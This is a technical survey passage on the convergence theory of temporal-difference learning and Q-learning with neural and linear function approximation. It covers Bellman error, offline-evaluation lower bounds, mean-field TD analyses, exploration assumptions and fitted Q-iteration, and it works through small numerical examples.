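If neighbouring states have similar errors, most of the error cancels when the Bellman error is computed. At γ = 0.99, a value function that is too high by 100 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 1. A value function with independent errors of +1 or −1 also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, although its predictions are 100 times as accurate.

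Applying the formula repeatedly along a trajectory shows that the value error is the expected discounted sum of future Bellman errors. If the largest Bellman error over all states is C, the largest value error is therefore between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, this range runs from about 0.5 to 100.

Fujimoto and colleagues state the same bounds for averages weighted by discounted visits from the start of an episode, but the averaged bounds do not hold in general. For example, in a long corridor with γ = 0.9 where only the 20th state has a Bellman error, the average value error is twice their upper bound. The averaged bounds do hold when the weights come from the policy's stationary distribution.

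The other reason is missing transitions. If the policy can later reach a state–action pair that has no outgoing transition in the data, a value function can have zero Bellman error on all the data and still have an arbitrarily large value error on a pair in the data. This happens in the chain when the data contain only its first transition.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested both effects on five simulated robot tasks. They compared residual minimisation with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains on frozen targets. The tasks and the evaluated policies were deterministic, so residual minimisation did not need double sampling. The table shows the results for their noisiest data, collected by a policy that took a random action half the time and added noise to its other actions. The table expresses value error as a fraction of the average true value.

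| Task | Squared Bellman error, residual minimisation | Value error, residual minimisation | Squared Bellman error, frozen targets | Value error, frozen targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

On Humanoid, frozen targets gave a Bellman error about 7,000 times as large as residual minimisation did, but a value error only about one-sixth as large. The networks clearly had enough capacity to satisfy the Bellman equation, and residual minimisation satisfied it by adjusting the next states' values.

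The Bellman error is more useful on-policy, where it correlated strongly with the value error among functions trained by the same method but still ranked different methods wrongly. The loss for frozen targets is no better as a measure of accuracy, but training cannot change those targets to make them easier to fit.

Frozen targets still depend on extrapolation. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a round that fits its frozen targets exactly reduces the largest error on the data if γ times the largest average error at the next state-action pairs is below the current largest error on the data. The network must therefore generalise to unseen next pairs during training, whereas a regression model needs to generalise only afterwards.

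### When no algorithm can learn from the data

A better algorithm cannot always make up for missing data. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove a lower bound that applies to every method for estimating a policy's value from fixed data. The bound is for undiscounted episodes of H steps with rewards between −1 and 1, and it holds even under two assumptions that look favourable.

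- The value function of every policy, at every step, is an exact linear function of d known features.
- The feature vectors have length at most 1, and at every step the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ is 1/d, the largest value it can have.

When episodes last one step (H = 1), the problem is ordinary regression, and least squares estimates the d parameters from n samples with a squared error of order d/n. For longer episodes, some environments require on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate the value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. For d = 20 and H = 10, (d/2)ᴴ is 10 billion.

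The construction for d = 20 works as follows.

1. Each step has ten ordinary states and one special state. The data contain only ordinary states.
2. The special state's feature vector is the sum of ten ordinary feature vectors divided by √10, which gives it length 1. By linearity, its value is √10 ≈ 3.2 times that of an ordinary state.
3. One of the two actions in an ordinary state leads to the next special state. Going back one step therefore multiplies the values by √10.
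4. In the data, the only informative rewards come at the last step. They are +1 or −1 and average either 0 or 0.00001. After ten multiplications by √10, this becomes a starting value of either 0 or 1.

Telling the two cases apart means detecting a bias of 0.00001 in a coin, which takes about 1/0.00001² = 10 billion tosses. The rewards at the special states would reveal the answer much sooner, but the data never include those states, even though the data cover every feature direction.

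The extrapolation matrix W shows the same effect. In the row of W for a transition to a special state, the entries sum to √10, but the convergence condition for target networks requires a sum of at most 1. Adding parameters does not avoid the bound, because a larger class of value functions still contains these hard cases.

Wang and colleagues describe two stronger assumptions under which a manageable number of samples is enough. One limits the mismatch at each step between the data and the states that the policy reaches next. The error bound contains the product of these mismatches over all H steps, and in the hard example each is about d/2. The other, completeness, requires the Bellman operator to map every linear function to a linear function. A model that can represent every function of state and action satisfies completeness automatically. But its features have as many independent directions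 as there are state–action pairs, so covering every direction requires data from every pair.

With discounting, even unlimited data may not be enough to determine the true values. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) reduced the construction to two states and one feature. For example, suppose state 1 leads to state 2 with reward 0, and state 2 returns to itself with a fixed but unknown reward. The model predicts γθ for state 1 and θ for state 2, which can represent the true values whatever the reward is. If the data contain only transitions from state 1, the Bellman equation is γθ = 0 + γθ, and every θ satisfies it. At γ = 0.9, the data are the same whether the unknown reward is 1, which makes the true values 9 and 10, or 0, which makes both values 0.

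*Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) generalises this to d features. Its hard example has only one action per state, and the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ is q/d, where q = 1 is the best possible coverage. When q = γ², no amount of data is enough to estimate values accurately. At γ = 0.99, this q is about 0.98, so near-optimal coverage by this measure does not guarantee that accurate estimation is possible.

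Requiring the data to cover the states themselves helps but isn't always enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the data cover the reachable states but also include states that no policy can reach. Correlations between the two groups obscure the quantity the algorithm has to estimate, and the number of samples it needs grows with the number of states.

These are all worst-case results, so they show that some environments are this hard, not that typical ones are. Frozen targets did reasonably well on the robot tasks. Some failures come from the model rather than the data. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) gives an example in which linear methods fail but a tabular method succeeds.

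The one-parameter chain, which predicts w and 2w, can fail in the same way. If state 1 gives a reward of −4 and state 2 a reward of 1, the true values at γ = 0.9 are 5 and 10, so w = 5 is correct. But if one third of the updates fall on state 1, the average TD update is zero for every w, so training does not move w towards 5 on average, even though the data cover both states. With the second parameter u, TD learning on the same data converges to the correct values.

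## Allowing the features to change during training

In the theorems that bound how far a network moves, it moves so little that its features stay close to their random starting values. In the mean-field regime, neurons move enough for the features to adapt to the data. The tangent kernel then changes, and the spiral example shows that a changing kernel can make TD learning diverge even on-policy. A convergence proof in this regime therefore needs a different way to control training.

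### TD as a moving distribution of neurons

Let θ now stand for the parameters of a single neuron and φ(s; θ) for its output at state s. The network's prediction is the average output of its neurons, so it depends only on how the neurons are distributed. In the limit of infinitely many neurons with distribution q, the prediction is

f(s; q) = ∫ φ(s; θ) q(θ) dθ.

On average, TD learning moves each neuron with velocity

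v(θ; q) = E[(r + γf(s′; q) − f(s; q)) ∇φ(s; θ)].

The bracket is the TD error, which all neurons share. The distribution obeys the continuity equation

∂q/∂t = −div(q v),

which expresses that neurons move around but never appear or vanish.

If a fixed distribution q̄ supplies the target, the network minimises an ordinary regression loss,

H(q̄, q) = ½E[(r + γf(s′; q̄) − f(s; q))²],

and the motion of the neurons is a gradient flow on H. Once the target uses the current q, this is generally no longer true. Adding a small amount of mass at θ′ changes the potential that drives a neuron at θ in proportion to

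E[φ(s; θ)φ(s; θ′)] − γE[φ(s; θ)φ(s′; θ′)].

In a gradient flow, swapping θ and θ′ must leave this expression unchanged. The swap doesn't change the first term, but it generally changes the second unless every transition is as frequent as its reverse. The same condition applies to ordinary TD.

### A bound on the best moment of training

*Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) uses the Wasserstein distance between distributions of neurons in place of the missing objective. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance the neurons can move to turn one distribution into the other. Using it extends the distance argument for near-initialisation training from weight vectors to distributions.

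The network multiplies the average neuron output by a scale C. Setting C = √m, where m is the width, gives the near-initialisation regime, while a fixed C gives the mean-field regime. The data are on-policy, and f* is the fixed point of the Bellman equation after projection onto the functions that the unscaled network can represent. Because of the factor C, some distribution of neuron parameters that represents f* lies within O(1/C) of the initial distribution.

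As long as the neurons stay near that distribution, half the squared distance to it falls at a rate proportional to at least

(1 − γ)E[(f − f*)²] − c/C,

where c is a constant. The first term comes from the on-policy contraction. The second comes from curvature: over a distance of order 1/C, linearising the neurons causes an error of order 1/C², which the output scale multiplies by C. Adding up the progress over a training time T gives

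min over t ≤ T of E[(f_t − f*)²] ≤ X / (2(1 − γ)T) + c / ((1 − γ)C),

where X measures how much a distribution representing f* differs from the initial one.

The bound applies only to the point in training where the error is lowest. A learner that doesn't know f* cannot identify that point, and the theorem allows the error to grow again afterwards. The second term also remains however long training lasts. Doubling C halves this term, but it also halves the bound on how far the neurons need to move. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between accuracy and feature movement.

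For a finite network, the approximation error contains a factor that grows exponentially with the training time T and shrinks only like 1/√m with the width m, up to logarithms. Keeping the error constant while doubling the training time therefore requires roughly squaring the width.

### Where training can come to rest

Agazzi and Lu proved that if the distribution of neurons converges under mean-field TD, the limiting distribution's predictions equal the true value function. Each neuron has the form aφ(s; ω), where a is the output weight and ω contains the hidden parameters.

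1. The output weight of a neuron with hidden parameters ω moves at speed E[δ̄(s)φ(s; ω)], where δ̄(s) is the average TD error at s.
2. If the neurons at a fixed point cover the hidden parameter space, this speed must be zero for every ω.
3. The functions φ(·; ω) together can approximate any function of the state, so δ̄ must be zero. The Bellman equation then holds at every state the policy visits.

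The proof must also show that training does not lose this coverage in the limit. A continuous flow cannot open a gap in finite time. Near an incorrect limit, the output weights of some neurons would keep growing, which contradicts convergence. The proof extends Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach's 2018 result for supervised learning to TD learning, which lacks the gradient structure of the supervised setting.

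This result is stronger on accuracy than Agazzi and Lu's result for near-initialisation networks with fewer parameters than states, which establishes local fixed points. But the stronger result assumes convergence, so it doesn't rule out predictions that oscillate forever or diverge.

### Adding noise and weight decay

Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, proved that a regularised form of mean-field TD does converge, and that the guarantee applies to the final distribution of neurons. They add weight decay of strength λ, which pulls every neuron towards zero, and random noise of strength τ:

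dθ = (v(θ; q) − λθ) dt + √(2τ) dW,

where W is Brownian motion. With the target frozen at q̄, this process minimises

F(q̄, q) = H(q̄, q) + (λ/2)∫‖θ‖² q(θ) dθ − τ × entropy(q).

F is convex in q and has a unique minimiser, T(q̄). In TD learning the target keeps changing, so the minimiser T(q) moves as the neurons are trained.

The proof requires ρτ > L_p for convergence. The relaxation rate ρτ describes how quickly noise and regularisation bring the neurons to equilibrium. The factor ρ is the constant in a log-Sobolev inequality, which bounds a distribution's divergence from equilibrium by the strength of the forces pushing it back. L_p measures how sensitive the frozen-target problem is to movement of the neurons that supply the target.

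The first lemma concerns the gap G = F(q, q) − F(q, T(q)), which is how far the network is from solving its current regression.

1. Let S be the root-mean-square speed of the neurons' distribution under the combined TD, decay and noise forces. Relaxation lowers G at rate S², and the log-Sobolev inequality gives S² ≥ 2ρτG.
2. The moving target can raise G at a rate of at most S × L_p × W, where W is the Wasserstein distance from q to T(q). The same inequality gives W ≤ √(2G/(ρτ)), which is at most S/(ρτ).
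3. Together these give dG/dt ≤ −(1 − L_p/(ρτ))S² ≤ −2(ρτ − L_p)G.

So G decays exponentially. This shows that the network keeps up with its moving minimiser, but the minimiser itself might never settle. The second lemma rules that out by showing that T is a contraction. If two target distributions are a distance W apart, their minimisers are at most (L_p/(ρτ))W apart. There is therefore exactly one distribution q* with T(q*) = q*, and

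distance(q_t, q*) ≤ √(2ρτG(0)) / (ρτ − L_p) × exp(−(ρτ − L_p)t).

The structure resembles Asadi and colleagues' comparison of the optimisation force with the target force, but here it applies to distributions of neurons.

Neither lemma needs on-policy data. The accuracy bound does. If some distribution q_V represents the true value function V exactly, then

E[(f(s; q*) − V(s))²] ≤ τ KL(q_V ‖ g) / (1 − γ),

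where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and g is the Gaussian with variance τ/λ in each direction, to which the neurons would relax without data. If the network can represent V only approximately, the bound on the root-mean-square error gains a term of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the approximation error.

### How much regularisation the theorem needs

The condition ρτ > L_p is very demanding because it requires the weight decay λ to exceed L_p. Each neuron's output is bounded, so only weight decay restrains neurons far from zero. The equilibrium distribution therefore has the same Gaussian tails as g, and ρ is at most λ/τ. More noise can bring ρτ closer to λ but never above it.

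In the one-parameter chain, for example, a network of linear neurons predicts w and 2w, where w is the average parameter. These neurons are unbounded, but the two constants are easy to calculate: ρτ = λ, and L_p is γ times the average product of the features at successive states. With rewards of −4 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the true values are 5 and 10.

| | On-policy data | Equal sampling |
|---|---|---|
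| Average change in w | 2 − 0.4w − λw | −1 + 0.2w − λw |
| Decay needed for convergence | none | above 0.2 |
| Decay the theorem requires | above 3.6 | above 2.7 |
| Prediction for state 2 at that limit | 1 | −0.8 |
| True value of state 2 | 10 | 10 |

With equal sampling, the target pushes w away from its fixed point at rate 2.7, while the regression pulls it back at rate 2.5. Training therefore converges with any decay above 0.2, but to predictions with the wrong sign. The theorem requires a decay of 2.7 because its relaxation rate leaves out the regression's pull. On-policy, the accuracy bound applies, but at λ = 3.6 it permits a root-mean-square error of about 21, compared with an actual error of 9. Reducing the noise doesn't tighten the bound, because τ cancels from it when q_V is a shifted copy of g.

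The low on-policy prediction follows from a more general limit. Settai and colleagues give the formula L_p = γE[L(s)L(s′)], where L(s) is the largest gradient that a neuron's output can have at state s. Suppose L is the same at every state and the network predicts 0 when its neurons follow g. Write ‖·‖ for the root-mean-square size under on-policy sampling. A fully solved regularised regression then satisfies

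‖f‖ ≤ ‖labels‖ / (1 + ρτ/L²).

When ρτ > γL², the labels are more than 1 + γ times as large as the predictions. At the fixed point, the labels have size at most ‖r‖ + γ‖f‖, where r is the expected reward. Combining the two inequalities gives ‖f‖ < ‖r‖. If every reward is 1 and γ = 0.99, every true value is 100, yet the root-mean-square prediction must be below 1. A sharper estimate of L_p could relax this limit, but with the published formula the theorem cannot guarantee accurate predictions in such a problem.

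The experiments did not come close to meeting the theorem's condition. Settai and colleagues trained networks of 4,096 neurons to evaluate fixed policies on Asterix and Breakout in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They used γ = 0.99, λ = 0.1 and an output scale of 100. With these settings, their formula gives an L_p of at least 9,900, while ρτ can be at most 0.1. On Asterix, the TD error of the unregularised network first fell and later rose, and weight decay prevented the rise. On Breakout, training was already stable. Noise added little in either game. These results suggest that mild weight decay can help, but the theorem doesn't explain why, and Settai and colleagues present them only as an illustration.

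The theorem also assumes infinitely many neurons, continuous time and exact averages over the data. It gives no width or number of samples at which a real network would behave this way.

### Learning from a finite network's first updates

*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses finite networks, sampled data and ordinary gradient steps without noise or weight decay, but it restricts the environment.

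Each episode has H stages, and each observation x is a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Every stage has its own two-layer ReLU network, and training changes both layers. The program collects a batch of new episodes with random actions, takes one gradient step on a sample from the batch, and copies the updated networks into the target networks. It repeats this K times. The labels use the highest value predicted for any next action, as in Q-learning.

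The transitions and rewards ensure that the expected label for action a is a constant plus a quadratic function of the observation x, c_a + xᵀC_a x, even when a partly trained ReLU network supplies the next-state values. Learning useful features means finding the directions in x that affect xᵀC_a x, where the matrices C_a are unknown.

A stage's first informative update is the first whose labels contain enough of this quadratic signal. Li and colleagues prove that this gradient step changes the hidden weights so that the features correlate better with the signal. They measure the improvement with the output weights fixed at their initial random signs, to isolate the hidden layer's contribution. The improvement is proportional to the square of the signal's strength if the batch and the network are large enough.

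They also compare the full update with one that trains only the output layer and its biases, using the same data, targets and step size. On average, the full update recovers 2(d + 1) times as much of the quadratic signal, or 22 times when d = 10. With five stages and two actions, however, the full update recovers only about 0.15% of the signal, and the output-layer update about 0.007%.

This advantage over training the output layer alone doesn't require the features to change much. The factor 2(d + 1) is the ratio between two eigenvalues at initialisation, one for the tangent kernel of the whole network and one for the output layer's part of that kernel, so a network that stays near its initialisation has the same advantage.

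### How an inaccurate target can still teach

Li and colleagues then follow training over many updates in a narrower family of problems. These problems have two actions, a = +1 and a = −1, and give a reward only at the last stage. Under the random policy that collects the data, both actions have the same value at every earlier stage. A useful signal reaches those stages only because the labels take the maximum over the next actions.

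Suppose the network for the next stage predicts c + aβg(x′), where g is a quadratic feature with mean zero and β is positive. The higher of the two predictions is c + β|g(x′)|. Next states with positive g are slightly more likely when a has the same sign as the corresponding feature at the current state. Since g reaches much larger positive values than negative ones, those next states also have a larger |g| on average. The expected label for the current stage therefore contains a term that is larger for the better action.

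The sign of this term is correct for any positive β, so the next stage's network doesn't have to be accurate. In the five-stage example with d = 10, the last stage has recovered only about 0.15% of its signal when it supplies labels for the stage before it, but with enough data the earlier stage's hidden weights already move in a useful direction.

All stages that have received a signal keep training. At each update, a stage's error in its action preferences shrinks by a definite fraction, and at most an eighth of that fraction of the next stage's error takes its place, apart from sampling and width errors. After K updates, every prediction is within

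exp(−λ₂K/(16H)) + sampling and width errors

of the optimal value, up to a constant that is the same for both actions and so does not affect the choice between them. Here λ₂ is an eigenvalue of order 1/d, about 0.03 at d = 10. No stage has to finish a regression before the previous one can learn, in contrast to proofs that solve each frozen-target regression almost completely.

### What makes the construction easy

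The separate networks remove the feedback that makes TD learning diverge on the two-state chain. In that chain, both states share a parameter, so an update at state 1 raises its own target. In Li and colleagues' construction, the labels for one stage come from a different network, and the last stage has fixed labels, so errors can pass only from later stages to earlier ones.

Coverage is also as good as it can be. Whatever the agent does, its chance of reaching any region of next states differs from uniform by at most 12.5%, and random actions make the observations exactly uniform at every stage. With enough data, the gaps in coverage that make offline evaluation hard therefore cannot arise.

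The drawback of such weak transitions is that early actions hardly matter. With d = 10 and the smallest number of hidden features the construction allows, the coefficient β of the optimal values is 1/16 at the last stage and at most 0.00013 at the stage before. A network that gives both actions the same value at that earlier stage is therefore within 0.00013 of the optimal values, apart from the harmless constant. The uniform error bound shows that the network has learned which action is better there only if the bound is below 0.00013.

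Li and colleagues also bound the total reward lost by exploring first and then following the learned policy. At d = 10, their sufficient condition for this bound requires about 2 × 10¹⁴ episodes per stage, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Below that number, they use the trivial bound of one unit of lost reward per episode.

### Two routes, and what each gives up

Settai and colleagues place few restrictions on the environment and let neurons move far from where they start. But they need regularisation strong enough to outweigh the bootstrapped target, which can also suppress the long-run rewards that the network is supposed to predict. Li and colleagues avoid that bias, and their result covers training that a computer can run, but they assume an environment without the feedback that makes TD learning difficult.

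Their networks also stay close to initialisation. Each hidden weight vector starts with length 1 and moves by at most

6(K/H)√(d/m)

over all K updates, where m is the width. Keeping the width error in the final bound constant requires m to grow like (K/H)⁵, up to logarithms, so the permitted movement shrinks as training gets longer. The proof follows the predictions using the tangent kernel at initialisation and treats later changes as errors. It shows that small movements of the hidden weights can carry useful information, which is a weaker claim than learning substantially new features.

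A proof that combines the advantages of both would have to let the kernel change substantially without requiring regularisation to dominate the target. The one-parameter chain suggests that such a proof could count the regression's own pull, which the mean-field condition leaves out. With equal sampling, this pull offsets 2.5 of the target's 2.7, so counting it would reduce the required weight decay from 2.7 to 0.2. For nonlinear neurons the pull depends on features that change during training, so the proof would also need to show that these features remain good enough to fit the labels.

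## Extending the argument to Q-learning

Policy evaluation predicts the rewards that a fixed policy will collect. Q-learning instead estimates the values of the best possible policy. After a transition from state s and action a to state s′ with reward r, it moves the prediction Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum running over next actions a′.

The action with the highest current prediction is the greedy action. The matching operator, the Bellman optimality operator T, is

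(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[max Q(s′, a′)].

Its fixed point Q* contains the optimal action values, and an agent that always takes the greedy action under Q* collects as much reward as possible.

The contraction argument carries over to Q-learning with a table. If every action value changes by at most c, their maximum also changes by at most c, so T multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The proofs for networks use average errors instead, and the maximum causes problems for those.

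### Why the on-policy proof fails

The on-policy proof requires the state-action pairs used in the targets to have the same distribution as the pairs being updated. In Q-learning, an exploration policy chooses the actions whose values are updated, but the targets always use greedy actions.

A single state is enough to show the effect. Suppose it has two actions that both lead back to it with reward 0, so both true values are 0. Let γ = 0.9 and let the model predict w for action 1 and 2w for action 2. When w is positive, action 2 is greedy and both targets are 1.8w, as in the two-state chain. When w is negative, action 1 is greedy and both targets are 0.9w. The table shows the average change in w, divided by the step size.

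| Exploration | w positive | w negative |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions equally often | +0.2w | −1.15w |
| Greedy action 95% of the time | −0.34w | −0.205w |

With equal exploration, w converges if it starts negative and diverges if it starts positive. The data come from the exploration policy's stationary distribution, so they would be on-policy for evaluating that policy.

The maximum in the Q-learning target can also stop a divergence. Suppose the model predicts w for action 1 and 2w + u for action 2, the agent tries both actions equally often, and the predictions start at 10 and 20. The errors first grow as they did on the chain, and the prediction for action 2 peaks at about 34. It then drops below the prediction for action 1, so action 1 becomes the greedy action. From there both predictions decay to 0, halving about every 45 units of time.

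The second row of the table describes ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1. This policy takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise, so the data depend on the current predictions. This dependence helps w converge here, because most updates are to the greedy action, whose value is used in the targets. For any ε below ⅔, w converges.

But the data now change abruptly when the greedy action changes. Suppose action 1 has a reward of 1 and action 2 has a reward of −1, with true values of 10 and 8. With ε = 0.1, the average change in w is −1.85 just above w = 0 and +0.85 just below it. No value of w makes the average change zero, so w keeps crossing 0 while the greedy action switches back and forth.

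This complicates the near-initialisation proofs. They bound how far the weights move, but a tiny movement can change the greedy action and therefore most of the data.

### Conditions on the exploration policy

One way round the changing data is to fix the exploration policy and assume that it resembles the greedy policies closely enough. Cai and colleagues do this for their two-layer network. Let f₀ be the network's linearisation. For any two weight settings W₁ and W₂ in the ball, they assume

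E[(f₀(s, a; W₁) − f₀(s, a; W₂))²] ≥ (γ + ν)² E[(max f₀(s, ·; W₁) − max f₀(s, ·; W₂))²]

for some ν > 0, where s and a come from the exploration data and each maximum runs over actions.

This inequality replaces on-policy sampling in the distance argument. Let u be the error at an updated pair, and let v be the resulting error in the maximum at the next state. The next state has the same distribution as the current one, so the assumption gives E[v²] ≤ E[u²]/(γ + ν)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

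E[u²] − γE[uv] ≥ (ν/(γ + ν)) E[u²].

The factor ν/(γ + ν) replaces 1 − γ, and the rest of the proof gives the same rates as for TD learning in both the number of updates and the network width.

Cai and colleagues call the assumption strong, and knew of no weaker one even for linear models. Its strength depends on the number of actions, A. Some action b has an average probability of at most 1/A under the exploration policy. If two functions both make b greedy in every state and differ only in the value of b, by a constant c, then the left side of the assumption is at most c²/A and the right side is (γ + ν)²c². The assumption therefore requires γ < 1/√A, which is 0.71 for two actions, 0.5 for four and 0.24 for the 18 actions of an Atari controller.

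This limit applies whenever the ball contains two such functions, so a more expressive network is more likely to violate the assumption. A table with two actions violates it at γ = 0.9, even though tabular Q-learning converges. The one-parameter model is less flexible and can satisfy the assumption if fewer than about 25% of the updates fall on action 1, though the true limit for that model is one third.

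On a real network, a single pair of weight settings in the ball can refute the assumption, but confirming it requires showing that no pair violates it.

Xu and Gu (2019), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, treat ReLU networks of any depth and learn from consecutive transitions. They compare two matrices. Σ is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ at initialisation over the exploration data. Σ*(θ) is the same average after replacing each action with the one whose linearised output under θ is largest in magnitude. Their assumption is that, for some α > 1, the matrix

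Σ − αγ²Σ*(θ)

is positive definite for every θ.

Taken literally, this condition never holds for their network. Scaling one layer of a ReLU network up and the next one down by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged, so Σ is zero in that direction and subtracting Σ*(θ) cannot make the difference positive. The proof only requires the difference to be non-negative in every direction. This weaker condition implies Cai and colleagues' assumption, which Xu and Gu say would be enough for their analysis, so it is subject to the same limit on γ.

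Their bound on the average squared error over T updates has three main parts:

- the squared error of the best approximation to Q*, times 3/(1 − γ)²,
- a term of order 1/√T, up to logarithms,
- a width term of order √(log T · log m)/m^(1/6), where m is the width.

The factor in the first part is doubtful. Xu and Gu obtain it by assuming that T followed by a projection shrinks the error at every state–action pair by a factor of γ. T shrinks the largest error, but the projection minimises an average error and can increase the error at individual pairs.

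*On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (2022) objects to the width term because it grows with the number of updates T, so that at a fixed width no number of updates guarantees an arbitrarily small error. This is correct, but the growth is slow. Going from a thousand updates to a million multiplies √(log T) by 1.4, and making the network about eight times wider offsets this, apart from the factor of log m. The assumption about exploration is a much more serious restriction.

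### Starting close to the solution

*On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023) analyses DQN with ε-greedy exploration, so the training data change as the network learns. It assumes that some weight setting W* reproduces Q* exactly. If training starts close enough to W*, the distance between the weights and W* shrinks by a constant factor per iteration (linear convergence), up to an estimation error of order 1/√N for N samples.

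The theorem gives a lower and an upper limit for ε at each iteration. A larger ε allows training to start further from W*, and a smaller one makes it converge faster, which supports the common practice of reducing ε during training. A smaller ε also speeds up convergence in the one-state example, where the decay rate for positive w is 0.4 − 0.6ε.

Here an assumption about the starting point replaces the one about exploration. Nobody can check this assumption in advance, because W* is unknown. It also fits poorly with overparametrisation, where other weight settings near W* make the same predictions as W*, so nothing pushes training that starts at one of them towards W*.

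### Fitted Q-iteration

Another approach treats training as a series of regressions, each completed before the target network is updated. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020) study this simplified version of DQN, known as fitted Q-iteration, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*. In each of K rounds, the program draws n new independent transitions from a fixed distribution σ, computes labels with the previous network, and finds the network with the smallest squared error. After the last round, it acts greedily on the final network's predictions.

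The analysis bounds the error of each regression and then adds up the errors. In the simplest case, every regression is accurate to within η at every state-action pair.

1. T shrinks the old error by γ and the regression adds at most η, so the new error is at most η + γ times the old one. Over many rounds the error settles at or below η/(1 − γ).
2. If the predictions are off by up to δ, the greedy policy can choose a slightly worse action at every step. Its action values fall short of Q* by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ).
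3. Together, the two steps give a loss of at most 2γη/(1 − γ)².

A regression on sampled data controls only the average error under σ, so Fan and colleagues' bound needs an extra factor φ. Let μ be the distribution of state–action pairs on which we judge the final policy, and let R be the largest possible reward. The average loss under μ is at most

2γφ/(1 − γ)² × (largest regression error in any round) + 4γ^(K+1)R/(1 − γ)²,

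where the regression error is the root-mean-square difference between the new network and T applied to the old one.

At γ = 0.99, the first factor is 19,800 even if φ is 1, its minimum. With rewards between −1 and 1, the values can be as large as 100, but guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires a regression error below 0.00005. Bringing the second term below 1 takes about 1,050 rounds.

### Coverage and closure

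The factor φ expresses the coverage assumption. Draw a pair from μ and then follow any m policies for one step each. Let κ(m) be the root-mean-square ratio, under σ, between the resulting distribution and σ, for the worst choice of policies. Then

φ = (1 − γ)² Σ mγ^(m−1) κ(m), with the sum running over m ≥ 1,

and the assumption is that φ is finite.

If σ is uniform over N pairs and some policies steer the agent to one pair with certainty, κ is √N, or 1,000 for a million pairs. In continuous spaces φ can be infinite. For example, if a wall stops the agent at exactly the same position from many starting points, some policies reach that position with positive probability, while a σ with a smooth density assigns it probability zero. Verifying coverage requires knowing the transition probabilities and considering every sequence of policies, including ones that no learner would try.

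The closure assumption is that T turns every network in the chosen class into a function that the class can approximate well. Without it, a round could produce labels that no network in the class can fit well, however much data there are. Fan and colleagues show that closure holds if the rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the current state, because averaging over next states smooths out the kinks that the maximum creates. They also argue that closure can hold for deterministic transitions, although the smoothness then depends on how steep the networks can be. Closure is easier to justify than coverage because it follows from general properties of the environment.

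Under both assumptions, the regression error falls at the usual rate for estimating a smooth function. If the rewards and transitions have smoothness β (roughly, β bounded derivatives) and the state has d dimensions, the rate is n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. For β = 2 and d = 4, this is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times the data.

The bound assumes that the program finds the best network in every round. Fan and colleagues cite overparametrisation theory to support this assumption, but the supervised convergence proof covers dense networks that can fit every label exactly, whereas their regression bound covers sparse networks, in which the number of nonzero weights grows more slowly than the number of samples. When transitions are random, a network that fits every label exactly also fits the noise in the labels, and the regression bound does not limit how far that network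 is from T applied to the old network.

### Data from a single trajectory

Assuming independent samples is also unrealistic, since an agent's stored transitions come from trajectories. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, May 2026) extends Fan and colleagues' analysis to dependent data. The extension assumes τ-mixing, meaning here that knowing the past changes the expected value of any function of the data k samples later, if its slope is at most 1, by an average amount that decays exponentially in k. It uses fully connected networks rather than sparse ones.

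The guaranteed rate drops from n^(−β/(2β+d)) to n^(−β/(2β+2d)). For β = 2 and d = 4, it drops from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times the data instead of 16.

Halgryn and colleagues attribute the loss to overlapping information in nearby samples, but they calculate an effective sample size of about n/log n, which would account for only a logarithmic factor. The rate is slower because their error bound contains the square of a measure of the network class's size, while the bound for independent data contains the measure unsquared. A sharper proof might therefore recover most of the loss.

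They also estimated the dependence in three standard control tasks. In trajectories from trained policies, it faded with time, though slowly in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. In training batches, which were contiguous blocks of stored transitions, it faded roughly exponentially in all three tasks. The theory requires a sampler that keeps the samples in order and never repeats one, which excludes DQN's usual method of drawing transitions at random with replacement.

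The theorem still assumes a fixed behaviour policy and coverage of all policies. It also assumes that label noise is independent of the state and action, which is false if some transitions are random and others are not.

### Linear Q-learning stays bounded

For linear models, recent work allows the exploration policy to change at every step. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, analyse the original algorithm, which has no target network, stored data, projection or regularisation. They build on a 2024 proof by Meyn that the weights eventually stay below a fixed bound.

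The exploration policy takes a random action with probability ε. Otherwise it chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(κQ(s, a)), a smooth version of the greedy choice. The factor κ is a constant κ₀ when the weight vector w has norm below 1, and κ₀/‖w‖ otherwise. For large weights, the action probabilities therefore depend only on the direction of w and change slowly as w moves. Under an ε-greedy policy, they can jump when w changes slightly, which would invalidate this part of the proof.

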